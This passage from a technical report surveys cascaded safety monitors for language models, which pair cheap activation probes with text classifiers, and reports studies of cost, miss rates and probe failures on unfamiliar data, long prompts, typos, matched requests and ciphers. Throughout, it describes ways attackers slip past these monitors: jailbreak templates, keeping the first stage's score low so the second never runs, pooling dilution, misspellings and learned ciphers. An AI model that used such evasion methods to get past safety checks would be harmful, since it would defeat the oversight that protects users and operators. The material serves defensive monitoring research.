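Anthropic's figures, given earlier, are about 377,000 operations per token for the probe and eight billion for the classifier. At those figures, escalating 5% of traffic uses about 400 million operations per token on average, a twentieth of what running the classifier on everything would use. The probe is only 0.1% of that total, so escalation reduces compute by a factor of almost exactly $1/f$.

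A text classifier uses much more compute as a first stage. In Anthropic's previous cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the first stage accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. Even with no escalation, the system would have used a third as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything, so escalating less would have saved little.

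The share $f$ has to be measured in tokens, not exchanges. A long conversation gives the probe's score more chances to cross the threshold, and the second classifier must then process all the preceding text. If 5% of exchanges are escalated and they are three times as long as the rest, the second classifier processes about 14% of all tokens, which is about a sevenfold reduction instead of a twentyfold one.

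### Harm that the probe clears

The classifier can't catch harm that never reaches it. If the probe clears a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges, and the second stage misses a share $m_2$ of the harmful exchanges it receives, the cascade's miss rate is

$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2 \;\ge\; m_1$$

Even a perfect second classifier leaves the miss rate at $m_1$. An operator can lower this floor only by improving the probe or by escalating more traffic. The bell-curve model from earlier in the report, with a probe that misses 10% of harm at a 1% false-positive rate, shows what escalating more buys:

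| Harmless traffic escalated | Approximate saving over running the classifier on everything | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 10% |
| 5% | 20-fold | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10-fold | 1.0% |
| 20% | 5-fold | 0.3% |

A cascade misses any harmful exchange that its first stage doesn't pass on, but it produces far fewer false positives. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing, covers the case where both stages must flag an exchange and their errors are independent. The two stages' catch rates then multiply, as do their false-positive rates. For example, if the probe passes on 97.5% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 88% of harm at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The gain in precision disappears if the second stage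 repeats the first stage's mistakes. According to the survey, this tends to happen when both stages are the same model with different prompts.

Another limit of the same kind is that the two-threshold rule flags harmless exchanges that score above the upper threshold, even if the second classifier would have classified them as harmless.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) found the recall limit in a cascade whose second stage is a component that makes the model refuse. A probe on the last token of the prompt controls whether that component runs. The probe caught most plainly worded harmful requests but missed a substantial share of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, so the refusal component never ran on those. Lowering the threshold would have produced more false positives on harmless prompts that sound unsafe. If the second stage were a text classifier, those extra false positives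 would mainly add computation, so the operator could accept a lower threshold.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the weak first classifier to score a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong second classifier never checks it.

The operator could run the classifier on a random sample of cleared exchanges to estimate how much harm the probe misses, but this takes a very large sample when harm is rare. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful and the probe clears 2.5% of harmful exchanges, only about one cleared exchange in 38,000 is harmful, and finding ten would require checking about 380,000.

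### The 2025 experiments

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a one-sided filter on prompts about biological weapons. The first stage cleared every prompt that scored below a threshold, and a large fine-tuned model judged the rest without averaging the two stages' scores. They compared several first stages, including probes, smaller language models, and a copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other classifiers.

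The probe with a moving average and the model with one retrained layer worked best, and either could reduce compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. When the whole system had to use less than 5% of the large model's compute, the probe was the best first stage. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic kept its models' architecture confidential.

At some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the large model alone, even though the first stage could only clear prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. For example, the large model alone might wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and correctly flag 90 of 100 harmful ones. If a lenient probe first clears 40 of those false positives but only one of the correctly flagged prompts, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.6% and the catch rate from 90% to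 89%. The operator can then lower the large model's threshold and catch more harmful prompts at the original false-positive rate.

The paper proposed two improvements. One is to include the first stage's score in the final score, as the single-threshold rule with averaging does. The other is to let the first stage flag obvious harm by itself, as the two-threshold rule does.

McKenzie and colleagues, also in 2025, sent a second classifier the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. They used the median instead of a probability of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated. For several text classifiers, the cascade performed as well as the classifier alone with a half to a third of the computation. For example, running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the 40% of cases nearest the median and combining it with the probe worked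 about as well as running it alone on every case. The cascade didn't improve on the peak performance of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but it came close with much less computation.

The median rule suits the data in that experiment, where half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In live traffic with one harmful exchange in 1,000, the median exchange is harmless, so the rule would send typical exchanges to the second classifier and skip those with high scores. It also has to rank a whole batch before escalating anything, so it can't stop a reply in progress.

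### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues published a larger test of the two-threshold rule in January 2026. They wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The second stage was a Gemini model prompted to detect these requests. Both detectors judged only what the user had sent, so the results don't show how a cascade would perform on the model's responses.

The harmless test data included short ordinary requests, very long requests containing whole code repositories, and both single questions and longer conversations about security that resemble attacks. The harmful data included short, long and multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The sets differed greatly in size, with about 33,000 short ordinary prompts and 17,000 jailbreaks but only 320 multi-turn attacks.

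To compare detectors with one number, the researchers took a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the different datasets:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted error uses a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on security questions that resemble attacks. The weight on ordinary traffic is high because attacks are rare, but it also means that a classifier can miss many attacks and still have a low weighted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, yet it missed 6% to 21% of the attacks, depending on the set.

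Each probe's threshold was set on validation data chosen to differ from the test data. For example, the ordinary validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the short ordinary test prompts were all about coding. No prompt appeared in both sets. This guards against a threshold that works only on the kind of data used to choose it.

Kramár and colleagues found an efficient way to search for a cascade's two thresholds. They start by sending every prompt to the language model, then gradually use the probe alone for prompts at both ends of its score range. At each step, they move whichever threshold adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model misclassifies.

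The selected probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Deferring a random 8% would have given an expected error of 2.59%, barely better than the probe's. The improvement came from sending Flash the cases where the probe was most often wrong and leaving the rest to the probe, including some that Flash would have got wrong. Deferring more than the best amount raised the error again.

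The study also reports that a cascade of the probe and Flash beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. This probably describes a different setting from the 8% result. Deferring 8% of prompts, if they are of average length, would reduce the cost only to about a twelfth, and reaching a fiftieth would mean deferring about 2%. An appendix lists the share deferred at the lowest-error setting as about 3% instead of 8%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

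A larger model isn't always a better second stage. Flash did better than Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers left Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost.

The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the 95% error bars are wide and overlap at most settings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe. The researchers trained 100 versions with different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error, so repeating the experiment could produce a noticeably better or worse probe. They also drew the cascade curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the best point look somewhat better than it would on new data. The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy, because a cascade that only matched Flash at a small fraction of its cost would still be useful.

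### Anthropic's static test

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their cascade on the same recorded attacks they used in their averaging experiment, again with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They used the small classifier as the second stage, varied the escalation threshold, and measured compute use and attack success.

The cascade let through fewer attacks than the small classifier running on all traffic, and used up to 100 times less compute. By the cost formula, a hundredfold saving means the classifier processed only about 1% of the tokens. At that rate, the system could still escalate about ten harmless conversations for each one it refused. The saving would be smaller on a platform where many users ask about chemistry. The production version escalated about 5.5% of live traffic.

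The experiment favours the cascade in two ways. The probe alone was almost as good as the small classifier, so it cleared few attacks. The attacks were also again fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to find new ones that keep the probe's score below the threshold.

### When the second classifier is worth calling

Escalating uncertain cases seems natural, but a second opinion is useful only if it is better than the first. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, define the value of a call as

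$$v = P_{\text{second}}(y) - P_{\text{probe}}(y)$$

where each term is the probability that a detector gives to the correct label $y$. The value is negative when the second classifier is further from the truth than the probe.

In one of their examples, the probe correctly gave a routine wrist scan report a high-stakes probability of 0.05. This score was uncertain relative to others in its batch, so a rule based on uncertainty escalated the report, and the second model wrongly gave it a probability near 1. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly scored this as low-stakes with high confidence, so the rule didn't escalate it to the second model, which would have corrected the mistake.

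Replacing the probe's score with the second classifier's makes the first case wrong but would have corrected the second. Averaging the two moves the probe's score only half as far, to about 0.5 in both cases. It therefore limits the damage when the second classifier is wrong, but also weakens the correction when it is right.

Pona and colleagues trained another small probe to predict $v$ from the activations and escalated the cases with the highest predictions. They compared this with the uncertainty rule on four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, escalating at most 35% of cases. AUROC was 4.0 points higher than under the uncertainty rule when Gemma-3-27B was the second model, and 4.4 points higher with a one-billion-parameter model that was worse than the safety probe overall. With the smaller model, the method stopped escalating at about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed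 80%, because further calls weren't helping. The rank correlation between predicted and true $v$ was only 0.33 for the strong model and 0.57 for the weak one. The predictions also come from the same activations as the safety probe, so an attack that disguises harm in those activations might evade both.

The second classifier can be less accurate than the first. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from the sessions of AI agents. At thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. On isolated requests, however, all three text models in the comparison did slightly better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%. The text models were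 prompted general-purpose models, and a fine-tuned classifier might have done better. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a cascade, but their results suggest that letting such a text model overrule the probe in agent sessions would discard many correct alarms.

Setting the thresholds adds uncertainty. In one experiment, Pona and colleagues looked for an escalation threshold that would keep the cascade's accuracy at 80% or more. Thresholds chosen only for meeting the target on validation data missed it on new data in 43.6% of trials. Adding a statistical test cut this to 5.6%, but no threshold passed the test in a third of the trials, and those that passed escalated 45% of cases on average instead of 21%.

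Such guarantees hold only if the traffic resembles the validation data, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probe thresholds did not carry over between datasets. In the bell-curve model with 5% escalation, if the scores of harmless traffic rise by one standard deviation, the escalated share increases to 26%, which raises running costs but is easy to notice. If the scores of harmful traffic fall by the same amount, the lowest possible miss rate rises from 2.5% to 17%, and running costs would not reveal the change.

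### Choosing between a cascade and averaging everything

Anthropic's cascade and full averaging give different decisions only when the probe's score is below the escalation threshold but the classifier's score is high enough for the average to flag the exchange. With equal weights and a flagging threshold of 0, an exchange with a probe logit of −5 needs a classifier logit above 5 to be flagged. If such exchanges are rare among harmful ones, the cascade misses very few harmful exchanges that full averaging would catch.

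The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much harm a cascade misses. With two equally good, independent detectors and a 1% false-positive rate, the probe alone misses 10% of harmful exchanges, and averaging both scores on every exchange misses 0.3%. A cascade that averages the scores only on the exchanges it escalates misses about 2.6% if it escalates 5% of harmless traffic and about 0.5% if it escalates 20%. Full averaging has less of an advantage when the detectors tend to miss the same exchanges, because the second classifier would catch less of the harm that the probe cleared.

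A cascade is the better choice when traffic is heavy, the text classifier is expensive, and the probe rarely gives harmful exchanges a very low score. The savings can also pay for a better second stage. For the same cost, an operator can run a classifier with 40 billion parameters on 10% of traffic or one with four billion on all of it. Averaging the two scores on every exchange is better when volume is low, when a single miss could be catastrophic, or when the operator has no good evidence about which exchanges the probe clears. Averaging is also safer against attackers who can experiment on the probe, because a very high score from the text classifier can still flag an exchange that the probe scored low.

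## How internal detectors perform on unfamiliar data

Developers often evaluate a probe by randomly splitting their labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This can overstate the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data, because both parts come from the same sources. Prompt datasets often contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, and each has its own style. If the harmful examples are one-line requests from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones are office emails, a probe that detects email greetings will score almost perfectly but miss a harmful request written as an email.

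In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how easily a probe could recognize which dataset a prompt came from instead of detecting an attack. Of the study's 17 prompt datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so the source alone determines the label for those eleven. A linear classifier reading the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B identified the correct dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

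### New datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* how badly a probe can perform when it learns from very few sources. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The probe read the residual stream in the model's last layer, at the last token of the prompt. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model.

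The probes were less accurate on three datasets from other sources. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. Larger models didn't help. With Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on one of the harmful datasets caught about 0.5% of the requests in each benchmark.

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. In a dataset with only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts the detector catches, and it can drop to almost zero if all the scores are somewhat lower than on earlier data. The harmful prompts might still score above the harmless ones, and a new threshold would then recover much of the loss. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC for these tests, so the results don't show how well the detector still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

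Fomin's probes learned from many more sources and lost less performance on unfamiliar data. They again read the residual stream near the end of the prompt. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a developer trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
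| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results on individual datasets varied widely around the averages. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist largely of direct harmful requests. It caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The best threshold also varied, from a probability of 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training at the same time, the Llama probe's detection rate on them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had helped the probe detect requests in the other.

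All of these probes read the residual stream. In the tests by Kawasaki and Lee described earlier, detectors that read attention weights transferred better between injection datasets than a last-layer linear probe did, so the losses may differ for detectors built on attention layers.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues tested which patterns their probes relied on. First they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words and short phrases. On familiar data its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate these datasets, although this doesn't prove that the probes used it.

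In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of a benchmark request. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process.

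The rewriting was imperfect. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", and a good detector might still flag such an odd phrase. GPT-4o's paraphrasing may also have made the prompts more like the harmless training data in style. Every paraphrase was harmless, so the test didn't measure whether the probes would catch a harmful request in the new phrasing.

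Reading a different layer or using a more flexible classifier made little difference. On AdvBench, a Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 23% of requests using the first layer, 32% using the middle layer and 42% using the last layer.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves to classify the text of the same four datasets, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. A text-based signal was therefore accurate on data where the probes failed, which is what fusion needs. However, the comparison was easy for the models because its harmless examples were ordinary instructions, with none of the borderline questions that cause most false positives.

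### Text classifiers on the same held-out datasets

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three detectors that read text. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier for injections and jailbreaks, Llama Guard 3 detects harmful content, and the third is Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to classify the prompt. Fomin matched the probe's false-positive rate to that of each detector in turn. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught. Indirect injections are commands hidden in text such as emails, agentic attacks are commands hidden in tool results, and extraction attacks are attempts to make the model reveal a password.

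| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Agentic attacks | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37 | 49 | 37 | – | 100 |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97 | 29 | 27 | – | 15 |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64 | 56 | 60 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 86 | 60 | 7 | 22 | 32 |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67 | 63 | 65 | 95 | 63 |

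The probe caught far more indirect injections than Llama Guard and the prompted Llama, even though it wasn't trained on the dataset they came from. PromptGuard 2 beat the probe on those attacks at the much stricter rate of 0.4%. Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2 have no results for agentic attacks because their input formats can't represent tool definitions.

Combining Llama Guard with the probe looks useful here, since Llama Guard is strong on plain harmful requests and the probe is strong on injections, but Fomin didn't combine their scores. Fomin also set the probe's thresholds using the harmless test datasets, whereas an operator would have to choose a threshold before seeing new traffic.

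The wording of the judge's prompt mattered as much as the choice of detector. On a smaller test of indirect injections, four versions of the prompt caught between 11% and 93% of attacks, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. A version with three worked examples caught 46% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same rate. Text classifiers can also fail on new data as badly as a probe. Among the other specialised classifiers, ProtectAI's caught only 8% of indirect injections, and Deepset's caught nearly all of them but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

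### Longer text

The Gemini study tested how probes trained on short prompts handle very long ones. Kramár and colleagues created harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. They built long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before, after or between the repositories. All the detectors below judged only the prompt, and the probes read the residual stream.

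| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| 20-head probe, highest single tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Attention probe, highest rolling window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long text | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
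| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

The differences come from pooling, the step that turns many token scores into one. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1 across the prompt. Suppose an attack spans 100 tokens with a value of 5 each, every other token has a value of −3, and the probe gives each attack token 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 99.7% of the weight and the score is about 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the ordinary tokens get three quarters of the weight and the score falls to −1. A plain mean does even worse because it gives the attack tokens no extra weight.

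Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. The MultiMax design has several heads, each with its own learned vector $v_h$, and adds up the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

$$z = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small MLP has transformed it. Harmless text around an attack can't lower the maximum. But longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms, because each extra token is another chance of a very high value. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of such a value, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. This may be why one MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

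The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. For one head, the formulas are

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\, v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad z = \max_t \bar v_t$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. The division makes the weights add up to 1 within each window, so distant text can't dilute the score. In the example above, a window inside the attack scores 5 at any prompt length. An isolated high value also has to compete with nine neighbours, which makes false alarms less likely than with a maximum over single tokens.

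Training on long text also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out. The attention probe trained this way had a weighted test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, which was trained only on short examples.

Better pooling didn't fix the probe's errors under the other distribution shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. Text classifiers can also become less accurate on long prompts, as the smaller Flash Lite did, so an operator can't assume that the text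 classifier will catch what the probe misses.

### Typing errors

Small changes in spelling or punctuation can affect a probe that reads one position. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on prompts from 29 datasets. It read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, mostly near the end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

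A typo changes the direction of the residual-stream vector at the misspelt token by 43 to 56 degrees, more than the roughly 35 degrees between the vectors at the ends of two unrelated prompts. The effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo in the middle of a long message therefore has little effect on a probe that reads the end, but one in the last word can change the probe's output.

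Designs that read many positions were much more stable. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate. As a harsher test, David and colleagues also put a typo in every second word.

| Probe | A few edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
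| MLP, mean over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention probe | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A more powerful classifier applied at the end of the message did no better than the linear one, so the problem was the position at which the classifier was applied. When errors occur throughout the message, a plain mean includes them all, but an attention probe or a maximum can still rely on the least affected tokens.

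For operators who want to keep a single-position probe, David and colleagues propose adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message. The probe reads the activation at the end of that text, where the effect of any typo has mostly faded. The system then discards the extra text and generates the reply from the original message. With this change, a retrained probe caught 98.7% of the misspelt attacks. Training the original probe on examples with typos raised its detection rate only to 93.8%.

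The study does not include a comparison with a text classifier. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that three language models interpreted the misspelt prompt the same way as the original in about 95% of cases. This suggests that a text classifier built on such a model might cope fairly well with misspellings, though its score could still shift.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject

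In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that are worded similarly, as a criminal's and a malware analyst's may be. The test used pairs of requests on the same subject, where one would help someone do harm and the other describes legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed all of them by hand. The main test has 70 pairs, and three further sets bring the total to 450.

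The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. For each of five models, the probe took the residual stream activations at the input to an MLP layer and kept the highest value of each across the prompt. It then measured how far the result lay along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. The threshold was set to catch 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests.

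AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models on a test combining new AdvBench requests with safe XSTest prompts, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. On the pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The Llama-3.1-8B probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds blocked no more than 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, so a good XSTest result doesn't show that experts who work on dangerous subjects will avoid being blocked. The results on the pairs also contrast with the 40% to 80% in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose probes had different training data, pooling and thresholds.

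The probes picked up some of the difference in intent, scoring the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the subject of a request also affects its score. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 12 and its harmless partner 11, while a harmful request about fraud scores 9 and its partner 8. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate on the others was 23% to 33%.

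Three other kinds of probe, trained on the same broad data, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Two classifiers that used only the text did worse. They were based on word and character counts and trained on the same 200 requests, and they had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the broad test but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs. A fine-tuned language model might do much better than these very simple classifiers.

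After training on some of the pairs, the probes could make the distinction again, with AUROC between 0.98 and 0.995 on the others. But a word-count classifier trained in the same way reached 0.955. The wording of the pairs evidently gives clues to the right answer, so the probes' success doesn't prove that they learned to recognise intent.

### Technical words that cause false alarms

Anthropic's probe from the averaging experiment gives most weight in training to the highest-scoring part of a conversation. He and colleagues argue that this encourages a probe to react to a few technical terms, so that it flags harmless discussions of biology. Their alternative starts from the same 16-token averages $\bar z_t$ but takes the mean of the eight highest:

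$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in T} \bar z_t$$

where $T$ is the set of the eight highest-scoring positions. For harmless training examples, they add a penalty when the scores are uneven:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\mu$ is the average of the $\bar z_t$, weighted by the same $p_t$. High scores count most, so a harmless text with one sharp peak gets a large penalty. He and colleagues don't recommend the penalty for harmful examples, because real attacks can have several separate peaks and the penalty tended to make the probe worse.

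At a 1% false-positive rate, the new probe caught 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier streaming probes. On chemical weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the eight highest windows raised the log-space AUROC from 78.9% to 81.0%, and the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Results varied by up to 2.8 points between training runs, so these gains are uncertain for any one model, but they appeared on all three models.

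The averaging probably explains less of this than He and colleagues suggest. Every token belongs to 16 overlapping windows, so one token with an extremely high score can still raise all eight selected windows. They also acknowledge that the probe does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

The study includes text classifiers made by fine-tuning the same language models. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B and use log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false-positive rates.

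| Test data | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.5% | 74.0% |

The probe held up better than the text classifier on the chemical test, which is the clearest case of a shift between training and test data. The training requests were synthetic, while the test's attacks came from human red-teamers and its harmless examples came from science benchmarks and ordinary chats. The probes used MLP outputs for the chemical data and attention outputs for the biological and general data.

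### Ciphers

Probes have an advantage when an attacker disguises text in a way the model can still interpret. For example, someone with fine-tuning access could teach a model a secret code and then send harmful requests in that code. A text classifier that wasn't trained on the code couldn't decipher them.

He and colleagues tested this with five ciphers, which replaced letters, rearranged them or turned them into numbers. They trained the probe once, on the original Llama-3.1-8B. When that model read enciphered text, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.60, apparently because the model couldn't understand the ciphers. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

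The low score on the original model matters less than it seems, since a model that can't read a request is unlikely to help with it. The later result suggests that the probe responds to some meaning that survives the change of alphabet, not only to familiar words and phrases. The test is still narrow, because the fine-tuning taught the model a cipher but didn't try to hide harmful intent from the probe. An attacker with the same access could try both. He and colleagues report no text-classifier results for the enciphered prompts, but Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues that found probes to be a stronger defence than language models against cipher attacks.

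### Remedies with evidence behind them

There is strong evidence that better pooling helps when the signal is present but diluted or in the wrong place. It cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to 3% and nearly eliminated the losses from a few typos. The choice of design also mattered more than random variation between training runs. In the Gemini study, the difference in test error between the plain linear probe and the best design was more than 13 times the typical gain from picking the best of 100 training runs. But pooling can't help a probe make a distinction it never learned. When David and colleagues tested five designs on left-out datasets without any typos, all five had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, compared with about 0.998 for the linear probe on a random split.

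More varied training data helps with that problem. Schwarz also built probes from about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them from the matched pairs. One method finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests after scaling down directions in which activations vary for other reasons. On the 70 pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. When the thresholds were also chosen without the pairs, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. These probes differed from the earlier ones in method as well as data, so the improvement isn't due to variety alone.

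Adjusting the training procedure without adding data has worked less well. Fomin tried seven standard techniques, including different weights for the datasets and a penalty for activations that reveal the source dataset. They changed average accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. One technique removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The probe had been using some of the same directions to detect harm, so removing them also removed useful information.

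Testing on left-out datasets helps a developer choose between probe designs, though it doesn't improve a probe by itself. For logistic regression, each round of training takes only minutes. David and colleagues used this test to check their added text, which raised the single-position probe's accuracy on left-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 39% to 47%. The test's results will still be too optimistic if the developer's datasets all resemble one another, because it covers only the differences between them.

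The single-position probe caught 97% of malicious prompts on a random split and 39% on the seven left-out datasets. An operator who fitted the weights of a combined score on the random split would trust the probe far too much on new traffic. Scores from the left-out datasets would give the probe a more realistic weight, provided the text classifier hadn't trained on them either.

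## Whether internal and text detectors fail together

Averaging works best when each detector catches attacks that the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied how far this holds for seven safeguards, including two probes and a guard model, and their results are less encouraging than Anthropic's. They tested the safeguards on two older open models. Vicuna-7B is fairly easy to talk into harmful answers, while Llama-2-7B-chat refuses much more readily.

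The guard model is an exchange classifier with eight billion parameters. One probe reads hidden states from a middle layer and the other from an early layer, so neither isolates the attention layers. Two filters check the prompt for improbable or odd text. The last two safeguards change how the model answers. One adds an instruction that encourages refusals, and the other has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. Any safeguard can stop an exchange by itself, and the system does not average their scores.

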